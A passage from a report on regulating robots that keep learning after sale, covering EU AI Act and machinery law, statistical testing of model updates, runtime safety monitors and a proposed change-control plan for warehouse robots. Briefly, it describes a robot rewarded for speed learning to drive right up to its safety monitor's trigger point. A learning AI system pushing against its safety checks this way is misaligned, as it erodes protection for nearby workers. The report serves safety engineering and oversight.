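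The regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected "at all times" to keep it safe. A robot in a building without wireless connections would still need some way to undo what it had learned, such as a reset that a technician could use on site. The regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction, which leaves room to argue, under the liability directive, that a manufacturer lost control of an unconnected robot on delivery.

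Where relevant, the manufacturer must also design the robot to tell operators what it is going to do and why. A light showing which way the robot will turn would help. A robot that has recently become faster might also need to warn people, since workers rely on how it drove last week to judge whether they have time to cross an aisle.

A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a robot does not comply with the regulation, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot. It must also tell the authorities if the robot presents a risk. Near misses recorded in data from the robots it has sold could give the manufacturer reason to believe that they do not comply.

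### Changes that the manufacturer foresaw

A change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned cannot be a substantial modification under either law. The tests differ in other ways.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the provider or manufacturer must have foreseen or planned the change | In the initial conformity assessment | Not specified |
| Effect of the change | Affects compliance with the technical requirements, or alters the intended purpose | Creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk |
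| Further condition | None | Needs protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures for stability or strength |
| Special rule for systems that keep learning | Documented pre-determined changes are exempt | None |

The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers more leeway, because a company could argue that it foresaw a change even if it never showed an assessor a plan. That argument would be much stronger if the company's risk assessment described the change. A vague note that "behaviour may vary" should not be enough, since every manufacturer would then include one and no learned change would count as substantial.

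If the manufacturer predicted in its risk assessment that the robots would speed up near people, it should have designed them to prevent dangerous speeds. The later change would not be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw it. But if the manufacturer did nothing to prevent dangerous speeds, the robots would have been non-compliant from the start.

Suppose instead that a robot learns something dangerous that its manufacturer never foresaw, and making it safe would require a new sensor connected to its safety controls. That looks like a substantial modification. But Article 18 places the duties on the person who "carries out" the modification, and here the robot changed itself, so it is unclear who that person is. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it supplied the learning software, but it could object that it did nothing after the sale. Authorities can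 make it act more simply by enforcing its duty to correct unsafe machines.

### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the rules for their own sector. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section B. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The EU said that the AI Act and the machinery rules might overlap and that machinery needed simpler rules suited to the sector.

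To keep the level of protection consistent, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to make. Either institution can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, a period they can extend by two more. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

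- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and robustness
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping logs
- Article 72, on monitoring products after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The duty to control feedback loops is in Section 2, so the Commission must reflect it. Article 19 may add little, because it requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and the Machinery Regulation already requires a year for logs of safety decisions. Monitoring after sale could matter much more, because a manufacturer that had to study its fleet's data might notice that the robots were speeding up.

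Article 43(4), with its exception for pre-determined changes, is not on the list. The Commission cannot easily add it, because its new power covers only the health and safety requirements in Annex III. The definition of substantial modification and the rules on repeating an assessment are in the regulation's main articles, which only Parliament and the Council can change.

Some of the duties on the list nevertheless refer to pre-determined changes. Under Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical documentation must describe these changes in detail, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. Article 13 requires the instructions for customers to describe the changes too. Article 12 requires logs that help identify possible substantial modifications, and Article 17 requires procedures for managing changes. A robot manufacturer may therefore have to document its planned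 changes without getting the exemption that the AI Act gives in return.

The practical loss may be small when the manufacturer assesses its own robot, because the Machinery Regulation already excludes foreseen and planned changes from its definition of substantial modification. The loss could be larger when a notified body has approved a safety system that learns. The manufacturer generally has to tell that body about changes to the approved design that may affect compliance, even if they are not substantial modifications, and the body may need to approve them. The best solution may be for the body to approve the permitted range of learning as part of the original design. A robot that learned within that range would then still match the approved design.

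The new requirements will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which here means those in machines that need an outside assessment by a notified body. Whether "self-evolving" includes locked models is disputed. If it doesn't, many built-in person detectors will be exempt from both the assessment and the extra AI requirements.

Industry groups wanted machinery out of the AI Act. VDMA, which represents German machine builders, argued that manufacturers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules. Cost is a concern in a sector where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Council of the European Union's text. The European Trade Union Confederation has opposed the EU's wider simplification programme as deregulation. Its objection has some force here because the move took effect in July 2026 and the replacement requirements may not apply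 until August 2028. The warehouse accident in February 2028 could fall in that gap. But the AI Act's rules for machinery would not have applied until August 2027, so the additional delay is one year. The Machinery Regulation's existing limits on learning will apply throughout.

Standards for the new requirements may not be ready when the requirements take effect. Until there are official AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, which are also late. Meanwhile, an EU country may let companies test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions if it first adopts rules for such tests and notifies the Commission. This could let a manufacturer lawfully test a learning system in a working warehouse before selling it.

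### A robot that learns only to work faster

Regulation 2026/1744 also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under new Article 6(1a), an AI system does not qualify if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of things like performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), a system does qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Article 2(2) of the Act does not list these paragraphs among the provisions that apply to machinery. But they explain a term in Article 6(1), which does apply, so they should still guide how regulators classify robots.

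Suppose the warehouse robot's learning software is designed only to finish each delivery sooner. Its manufacturer would call this performance optimisation, which is accurate if a separate limiter keeps the robot at a safe speed whatever the learning software requests. A fault in the learning software might then delay deliveries, but it would not make the robot drive dangerously fast.

Without the limiter, the same software could send the robot towards a person at a dangerous speed, so Article 6(1b) would probably make the software a safety component. The test is whether a failure of the software would endanger people, so it does not matter if, as the manufacturer might object, nothing malfunctioned in this accident because the robot learned to go faster as intended.

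That is only half of the test, because a system is high-risk only if EU law also requires an outside assessment of the robot. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, that requirement depends on whether a self-evolving system ensures a safety function, and software meant to save time does not obviously do so. An uncapped robot could therefore avoid the high-risk rules even though its learning software is dangerous enough to count as a safety component.

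A regulator could avoid this result by looking at the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the manufacturer relied on the robot's slow approach to protect people, keeping the approach slow is a protective measure, and the software that sets the speed performs a safety function. A notified body would then have to assess the robot.

| Design | Safety component under the AI Act? | Outside assessment needed? | High-risk AI? |
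|---|---|---|---|
| Learns speed below a fixed, separate limit | Probably not | No | No |
| Learns speed with no limit; person detection does not learn | Probably | Only if slow movement counts as a safety function | Depends on the assessment |
| Learns speed with no limit; person detection also keeps learning | Probably | Yes, for person detection | Yes for person detection, and probably for speed |

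The table applies only to a robot with no other feature that requires an outside assessment. It also shows that a manufacturer can avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reliable speed limit, and this gives manufacturers a reasonable incentive to add one. Regulators should be more wary of a company that avoids the rules by describing a dangerous system as a productivity feature.

In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. According to CERRE, they state that the AI Act's definition of a safety component is independent of the definitions in other product laws. Software can therefore count as a safety component under the AI Act even if it does not under the Machinery Regulation. The draft predates the July changes, so the Commission will have to take account of the new wording.

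### Medical robots

Medical devices remain in Section A, so a high-risk surgical robot will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028. Its manufacturer can then use the exception for pre-determined changes. For example, the manufacturer might describe how the robot will adjust its camera movements to each surgeon, and within what limits. If the notified body accepts the description, learning within those limits will not require a new assessment under the AI Act.

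The EU has also tried to ensure that assessors understand the technology. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI in medical devices under their existing medical designation must apply for a separate AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. A new list of specialisms includes a code for AI systems "that learn from their environment". The list has no product code for machinery, because machinery is no longer in Section A. A notified body that assesses warehouse robots may therefore not have to show the same expertise in learning systems under that scheme.

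By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other Section A laws already provide equivalent protection, so that companies do not have to do the same work twice. It can then limit some of the AI Act's duties for the products concerned, but not Article 43(4). Medical robots would lose the exception in Article 43(4) if lawmakers adopted the Commission's proposal to move medical devices to Section B and allow change-control plans under medical law instead.

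Under a transitional rule, a manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This condition is hard to apply to a robot that keeps learning. The manufacturer may say that the learning was always part of the design, but no assessor will have examined the robot's planned changes under the AI Act. If retraining changes how the robot moves its instruments, regulators will have to decide whether the manufacturer is still selling the old design.

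## Can each change to a learning robot be tested well enough?

The FDA's change-control plans and the AI Act's rule on pre-determined changes both rely on tests that a manufacturer runs after the first sale. Tests can measure how well a robot does its job, because it attempts the job thousands of times a week, but they are much worse at measuring how often it will injure someone. An update can make the robot both more productive and more dangerous.

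### How an improvement can make a robot less safe

Suppose the month-14 model raises the warehouse robots' on-time delivery rate from 97% to 99%, but takes half a second longer to recognise a person reaching across an aisle. Very few deliveries involve someone doing this, so the overall rate still rises.

One possible cause is forgetting, since retraining a neural network on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a real robot arm five tasks one after another and scored each task from 0 to 100. Models trained on a single task averaged 86.9, while the model that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and zero on the second, so a manufacturer that tested only the newest skill would have approved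 it.

Mixing old recordings into each round of training, a method called experience replay, raised the average to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the recordings prevented nearly all the forgetting. But when only 5% of the training batches came from old recordings, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. On one set of tasks, two large robot models lost 70 and 75 percentage points on earlier tasks without replay, and almost nothing with it. A little extra training restored forgotten skills, although that helps only if someone notices the loss.

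Neither experiment measured safety, but a robot could similarly forget to slow down for a reaching arm, especially if a month of new data contains hardly any examples. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by replaying old encounters with people in every round of training, but it can replay only the dangers it has recorded.

A robot's behaviour can also distort its data, as in the aisle that looked empty because workers were avoiding fast robots. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a similar problem with a blood test for early cancer. The test result will probably change what patients and doctors do, so the developer may never learn what would have happened without it. Likewise, if a robot brakes whenever it predicts a collision, its data can't show which predictions were right. Nobody appears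 to have measured how strong this effect is in working robots.

The dangerous situation may also be missing from the test. If someone reaches in front of a robot once in every 50,000 approaches, a test of 1,000 ordinary approaches has only a 2% chance of including it. Engineers can and should stage the situation with a dummy arm, but they have to anticipate it first.

### What a month without injuries shows

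The manufacturer could instead watch what happens in real warehouses. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without an injury, the manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The warehouse fleet runs 192,000 robot-hours in a 30-day month. A month without an injury shows only that the injury rate is below about 1.6 per 100,000 hours, or about three injuries a month for this fleet. The manufacturer could therefore see no injuries in one month from a model that will average three a month afterwards.

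The fleet would need to run for three million hours without an injury, or almost 16 months, to show an injury rate below one per million hours. By then the manufacturer would have replaced the model about 15 times. If one person were injured, the fleet would need about 4.7 million hours in total, or just over two years. At one injury per million hours, a fleet of this size would hurt about two people a year.

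When each robot learns locally, there is far less data for testing each change. One robot runs 480 hours a month, so a month without injuries shows only that the speed it has learned causes fewer than one injury every 160 hours. Collecting three million hours alone would take it more than 500 years.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, describe the same problem for self-driving cars, where showing a very low accident rate by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They propose combining test results with what engineers already know about the design, using cautious assumptions about how strong that evidence is.

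It is tempting to add up the hours from every version of the model. Suppose the first 13 months had passed without an injury, and the month-14 model had then run for a month without one too. How low a rate the manufacturer could claim would depend on how much the old hours count:

| Weight given to hours from earlier models | Equivalent hours | Upper limit on injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|
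| Full | 2,688,000 | 1.1 |
| Half | 1,440,000 | 2.1 |
| None | 192,000 | 15.6 |

Counting the old hours in full assumes that no update made the robots more dangerous, which is what the manufacturer was trying to find out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. It says that borrowing evidence from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine learning, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to know what carried over.

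A middle course is to give partial weight to earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this with the safe driving record of a self-driving car that moves to a new operating environment, and treats the belief that the new environment is no worse as uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that applies similar reasoning to software changes. Partial weighting is more defensible than simply adding up the evidence, but somebody still has to justify the weight, and a manufacturer that wants to release an update has a reason to choose a generous one.

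Trying an update on a few robots first limits how many people a bad model can hurt, but it adds little evidence about rare injuries. Ten robots running for a week log 1,120 hours. If no one is injured in that time, the trial shows only that injuries happen less than about once every 370 hours.

Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If the robots normally have one near miss per 1,000 hours, the fleet would record about 45 in a week, and a jump to 90 would be hard to overlook. The manufacturer would have to assume that near misses and injuries rise together, which is plausible for collisions but less so for a rack that slowly works loose. The robot must also detect the near misses, and if its model has become worse at detecting people, it may record fewer of them.

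### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Tests of ordinary performance need much less data, but small permitted losses can still add up over successive updates. If each monthly model may be one percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates can lower the success rate from 95% to 83%. If each model is instead compared with the original, as the FDA asks, the same one-point allowance keeps the success rate at 94% or higher, as long as the tests are accurate.

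Drug researchers already knew this problem as bio-creep. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, treatment can gradually get worse. A 2021 study in *Biometrics* by Feng and colleagues examined whether the same thing could happen to medical software that a manufacturer updates without asking the regulator each time.

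They simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared six policies for approving them. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switched roles with each new proposal. Each proposal was acceptable by that definition, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

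| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Fell until the program was useless | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions and cap the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
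| The same comparisons, with more room for error after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version allowed bio-creep. Using the original version as the standard prevented this but allowed later gains to be lost, because once the program had become much better than the original, a clearly worse update could still pass. A robot manufacturer would have the same problem if it compared updates only with its first model. If fleet learning had raised the success rate from 81% to 97%, an update that lowered it to 82% would still beat the original.

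The two policies in the last rows avoided both problems, but they slowed improvement. When every proposal was four points better than the approved version, sensitivity averaged about 75% over the period under these policies, compared with 79% under a policy of approving everything. The delay seems justified for a robot that moves near people, unless the update fixes a known danger.

Chance is a separate problem. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, and the manufacturer proposes twelve bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

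1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Few manufacturers would propose twelve bad updates in a year. With three, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. Keeping that chance at 5% over twelve bad updates would require each test to have only about a 0.4% chance of passing a bad update, which takes more data. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all twelve use the same recordings, and none of those shows a person in a dark raincoat, the same fault could pass every time.

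A badly worded test can let through far more harmful updates than chance would under a well-worded one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives the example of an update whose true score is 0.20 worse, where the allowed loss is 0.05 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks updates only when the data proves harm would release this update about 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the limit would release it about 0.08% of the time. Finding no sign of a problem is therefore a poor reason to send a new model to 400 robots, particularly after a small test.

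Reusing test data weakens even a well-worded rule. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that a developer who sees the results every month gradually learns what scores well on that set. *BRIDGE* (2026) calls an update that looks better in validation but not on new data a "false improvement". The 2022 paper presents procedures that allow some reuse while limiting the chance of ever approving an unacceptable change. A warehouse manufacturer receives new data every day and could set some aside for each update, but it would soon run out of data on rare encounters with people.

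Testing updates is harder when conditions change. Feng and colleagues tried their error-capping policy in conditions where the better of two versions kept switching. The policy ended at 63% specificity, compared with 77% for never updating, because bad updates had looked good when tested. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that cope with such shifts. Warehouses change a lot, so a robot that tests well in a quiet February may have to work around twice as many temporary workers in December.

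Recent methods offer stronger guarantees for long series of updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement*, by Balachandran (2026), has people check only the cases where two models give different answers, because only those cases can make their accuracy differ. Where the models disagreed often enough to need checking, this took a median of 327 human labels, compared with 2,906 for checking cases at random. A single allowance for error can also cover an unlimited series of updates. But the main proof assumes that cases arrive independently, and a robot's movements affect what it sees next. Two robot models will also rarely command exactly the same movement, so nearly every case could count as a disagreement.

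*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) controls the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, while *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) limits the chance of ever deploying a bad version. The second limit suits a robot better. If 19 updates make deliveries faster and one causes the robot to break a worker's wrist, the low share of bad updates doesn't help the worker. However, the second method was built for AI systems that analyse data, and it tests them on simulated datasets where the right answer is known. A simulated warehouse can't provide the same certainty about real people.

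### Testing the limit instead of the learning

Engineers can avoid much of this by putting a simple, fixed safety system around the learned model and verifying that instead. In a common design, the learned model proposes a movement, and a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the robot while it works, calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if it made that movement. If it couldn't, a backup controller takes over and brakes. Fixed caps on speed and force apply throughout. Retraining doesn't change any of these parts, so the manufacturer doesn't have to verify them again every month.

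For a robot driving towards a person who is walking towards it, the distance needed to stop is roughly

d = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and w the person's walking speed. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the person covers in that time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second has to start reacting when the person is about 1.6 metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, 0.9 metres is enough.

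If the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every model the manufacturer might install, including one that has learned dangerous behavior. The remaining risk comes mainly from failures in the sensors, brakes and safety controls. Engineers can estimate that risk from component failure rates and how the system detects faults. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, has a level called "d" for safety functions that fail dangerously less than once per million hours. A manufacturer can support that figure before the first sale without running a fleet for 16 months.

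Assessors can also combine evidence from verification with evidence from operation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the verification of a vehicle's safety subsystems as prior evidence alongside its operating record, so a well-verified limit can reduce the hours of operation needed.

The assumptions can fail, sometimes because of the learning itself. If a robot learns to carry heavier loads and its brakes then slow it at only 1 metre per second squared, the required distance at 1 metre per second grows from 1.6 to about 2.6 metres. A monitor that still uses the old figure will brake too late, so the load needs a fixed limit too.

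The monitor must also detect the person. Many mobile robots use a safety-rated laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor. It detects legs well but can miss an arm reaching out from behind a rack at shelf height, which may be how the warehouse worker was hurt. A camera could capture the arm, but recognising it would probably take a trained model, so the manufacturer would again have to test a learned component. It may be simpler to keep the robot slow beside open shelves, whether or not it detects anyone.

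A learned model can also trigger the safety system more often than its designers expected. If the robot is rewarded for speed, it may learn to drive right up to the point where the monitor is triggered. The backup controller might then brake 50 times a day instead of once a week, which gives any flaw in it many more chances to cause harm. Frequent stops also annoy people, and a supervisor with a late shipment may look for a way to switch the monitor off.

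Some harms remain even if the system works perfectly:

- A heavy robot can pin a hand against a rack at low speed, unless a force limit also covers crushing.
- A robot can stay within every limit while it slowly loosens a rack that later falls.
- A badly stacked load can drop on someone after the robot has stopped.
- Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in front of a fire exit or while a rehabilitation robot is holding a patient upright.

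Fixed limits work very well for the warehouse robot, because the danger comes from its approach speed, which a simple program can measure and cap. They work less well for a household robot that has learned to put cleaning fluid in a drinks bottle, since no speed or force limit would prevent that.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with models that stop learning before they are used in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised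 learning, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

EASA has also proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where no human may be present. This doesn't mean that aircraft may learn in flight, because a developer can train a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator and lock it before submitting it for approval.

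Road vehicle authorities have been more explicit. In September 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed AI software that affects a vehicle's approval. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the working party thought each new version needed approval under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, before deployment. The carmakers' representative supported this view. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency added that developers would need to freeze and test the software first. The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

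GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, also summarises a more recent document, apparently a draft from the UN vehicle forum's AI group. According to the summary, regulated safety systems in cars do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have reassessed before releasing it as a controlled update. According to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, the group plans to submit a formal version of its reference document for the forum's June 2027 meeting.

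This approach permits a form of fleet learning, in which a carmaker collects data from its cars and retrains centrally, but it leaves no obvious room for local learning. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, one speaker told the working party before its May 2021 session that continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, was an issue for regulators to address. The working party ran out of time to discuss the speaker's proposal further and postponed it to the May session. If warehouse robots followed the same approach, the monthly model could continue with an approval step, but a robot could not retrain itself on site.

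In June 2026 the UN forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the resulting texts, draft UN Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. China published its own mandatory standard the same day, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. It requires an automated vehicle to stop itself safely in certain emergencies, such as when a driver fails to take over. The safe stop does the same job as a robot's backup controller, though a car on a motorway has fewer safe places to stop than a robot in an aisle.

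Locking a model between updates ensures that all the operating hours a manufacturer collects after each update come from one known model, unlike hours from 400 robots that have each learned a different speed. Rare injuries are no easier to count, though, because each new version starts with no operating hours of its own.

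## What would a change-control plan for a learning robot contain?

Testing cannot prove that a new model will never injure anyone, so a change-control plan for the warehouse robots would also need fixed limits, a cautious release and good records. No law yet prescribes such a plan for machines outside medicine. A manufacturer could borrow the three parts that the FDA recommends (planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects), add ideas from vehicle rules and robot standards, and work out the rest itself. Most of the numbers in the warehouse plan are proposals, and a real manufacturer would replace them with its own measurements.

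### What existing rules and standards cover

The most detailed rules on changing a machine after sale concern vehicle software. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a carmaker to record what each update is for, which systems it may affect and whether it passed its tests. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must also identify the vehicles that will receive it, check it against their last known software and hardware, and look for effects on other systems. The approval authority periodically checks the carmaker's decisions, particularly those not to report an update. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) mentions a newer series of amendments, which may require carmakers to change how they manage updates.

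The compatibility check could have revealed that the warehouse robot's old learned speed had not been tested with the new shared model, if the manufacturer counted each robot's learned speed as part of its configuration.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is more useful for setting limits than for managing change. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition lists a robot's safety functions and gives each a default level of reliability. Reduced speed, for example, means no more than 0.25 metres per second, and the function that enforces it should normally meet level d of ISO 13849-1. The article's summary of the main changes covers cybersecurity and robots that work beside people, but does not mention learning. The standard mainly covers robot arms, and driverless warehouse vehicles have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

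UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, focuses instead on the quality of a company's argument that its vehicle is safe, and does not prescribe particular tests or technology, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The company also has to collect data after deployment to check whether its assumptions still hold. The manufacturer of the warehouse robots, for example, might assume that people rarely reach across the aisles. If the data showed that they did so every hour, the manufacturer would have to revise its argument even if the robots had not changed.

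The closest published proposals for robots come from Wybe Labs, a company that is developing its own certification scheme. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) would authorise each robot for one type of task at one site, and limit its independence according to how it learns. A robot with a frozen model or checked updates could work most independently, and one that learns on site somewhat less so. A robot in a learning fleet would need supervision unless each site checked the updates first. The sequel, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), adds rules for monitoring robots and restricting those that drift from their approved behaviour, but gives no thresholds because Eide and Holt have no data from working robots.

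### Limits that learning cannot change

The first part of the plan would be the operating envelope.

| Limit | Proposed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with a person within 3 metres | 0.5 metres per second | Calculated from stopping distance |
| Speed beside open shelves | 0.3 metres per second, even if the robot detects nobody | Proposal |
| Speed elsewhere | 1.5 metres per second | Proposal |
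| Force on a trapped hand | 140 newtons | ISO/TS 15066 (2016), whose content is now in ISO 10218-2 |
| Space | Mapped aisles only, no stopping at fire exits, no contact with racks | EU machinery law requires a defined space; the boundaries are a proposal |
| Task | Carrying boxes of up to 50 kilograms between listed stations | EU machinery law requires a defined task; the details are a proposal |

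The 3-metre distance gives the robot time to slow down. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs a gap of about 2.8 metres to slow to 0.5 metres per second and still be able to stop before reaching the person, assuming the same reaction time, braking and walking speed as in the earlier stopping-distance calculations.

The speed limit beside open shelves deals with the arm that a floor-level scanner cannot see. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot has 9% of the kinetic energy it has at 1 metre per second. But it takes almost seven seconds, instead of two, to cover the last two metres, so a robot making 60 such approaches an hour would lose nearly five minutes of that hour. If a warehouse could not accept this delay, it could keep people out of those aisles or buy a safety-rated sensor to mount at shelf height.

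The force of a collision depends on the robot's weight as well as its motor. A robot weighing 200 kilograms with its load could exceed the 140-newton limit at 0.3 metres per second, so it would need a soft bumper that stops the wheels on contact. The manufacturer would have to measure the force with the heaviest load the robot may carry. The plan bans touching racks because a robot could learn to steady itself against one. Repeated gentle pushes could topple the rack after months, but a contact sensor would record the first one.

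Learning should never be able to alter:

- the speed limiter, brakes, emergency stop and scanner settings
- the map boundaries and weight limit
- the scoring rule
- the logs, the clock and the reset
- the tests that a new model must pass, and the data set aside for them

The safest arrangement is to put the speed limiter on a separate controller that can read the learned model's commands but accepts no changes from it. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption (EUR-Lex). Letting a model overwrite its own speed limit would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

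Nobody can list in advance everything a robot might learn. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that when a system keeps learning from its surroundings, testers have no stable model to test, and recommends that testing continue throughout the system's life. Fixed limits avoid much of this problem because they apply even to behaviour that nobody predicted.

However, a robot could stay within every limit and still learn something dangerous. It might discover that waiting in the middle of a crossing makes people step aside, and the people might step into the path of a forklift. To catch such habits, the manufacturer could compare the robots' current behaviour with the behaviour it had approved. Eide and Holt define the difference as

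Δ(t) = inf_{b∈B} ‖S(t) − b‖

where S(t) is the robot's measured state at time t, B is the whole region of approved states, and Δ(t) is the distance from S(t) to the nearest point in B. The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region, so ordinary learning does not raise an alarm.

They acknowledge that nobody can calculate this as a single number in practice. The warehouse manufacturer could instead track a few measurements for each robot, such as its usual approach speed, how often it brakes hard and how long it waits at crossings. But the measurements won't show a change in waiting time unless somebody thought to track it. So a plan can make surprises easier to notice, but an engineer will sometimes have to watch the robots, and workers will need an easy way to report odd behaviour.

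### Three classes of change

The plan would then sort changes by how much checking they need.

| Part of the robot | Free within the limits | Allowed after a test | Needs new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Choosing an approach speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second | A new shared model that chooses speeds differently | Raising any speed limit |
| Route | Choosing between mapped aisles | Using a new aisle of a familiar type | Entering an area open to the public |
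| Task | Changing the order of deliveries | Carrying a new shape of box | Carrying heavier loads or people, or pushing pallets |
| Recognising people | Nothing | Retraining by a method the assessor has approved | A new type of sensor or model |
| Learning process | Nothing | More data from the same kinds of source | A new scoring rule or an easier test |

The second and third columns follow the FDA's approach to medical devices. The first resembles the EU AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes. Requiring new approval for changes to the scoring rule is a proposal, and it seems justified because a small change, such as a larger penalty for lateness, could push all 400 robots towards their limits.

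It is safer to classify a change by the worst it could do within the limits than by the amount of new data. *Transfer Assurance* argues that checks should be more proportionate to the change in the model, since current practice would require a complete new safety case each time the model changes. But it also warns that even small changes in training data can affect a model unpredictably. A thousand extra recordings could leave the robot almost unchanged or make it worse at noticing people.

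*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends that engineers fully understand a proposed change before deciding on it. Engineers cannot fully meet that standard when they retrain a large neural network, because nobody fully understands what retraining does to it. They can understand why they are retraining it, where the data came from and which behaviour the limits will prevent, and a plan should require them to write down all three.

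Another objection is that manufacturers will write plans so broad that approval would permit almost any change. An assessor could test for this by asking the manufacturer to describe a realistic result that the plan would forbid. A manufacturer whose plan is to "improve navigation" would struggle to name one, while one whose plan lets the robot choose approach speeds between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second could name a speed of 0.6.

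A plan can also be too narrow. If it listed every box the robots could carry, the manufacturer would need new approval whenever a customer changed its packaging. CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as they have for medical software. Such examples would help here because two assessors could otherwise classify the same change differently.

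A manufacturer could also start with a narrow plan and ask to widen it later. Eide and Holt would let automatic rules tighten a robot's limits, but would require people to review any request to loosen them. They note that a better score may simply mean the robot has had easier work. If the warehouse robots had fewer near misses in February, for example, it might be because fewer people were at work.

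### Testing the monthly model

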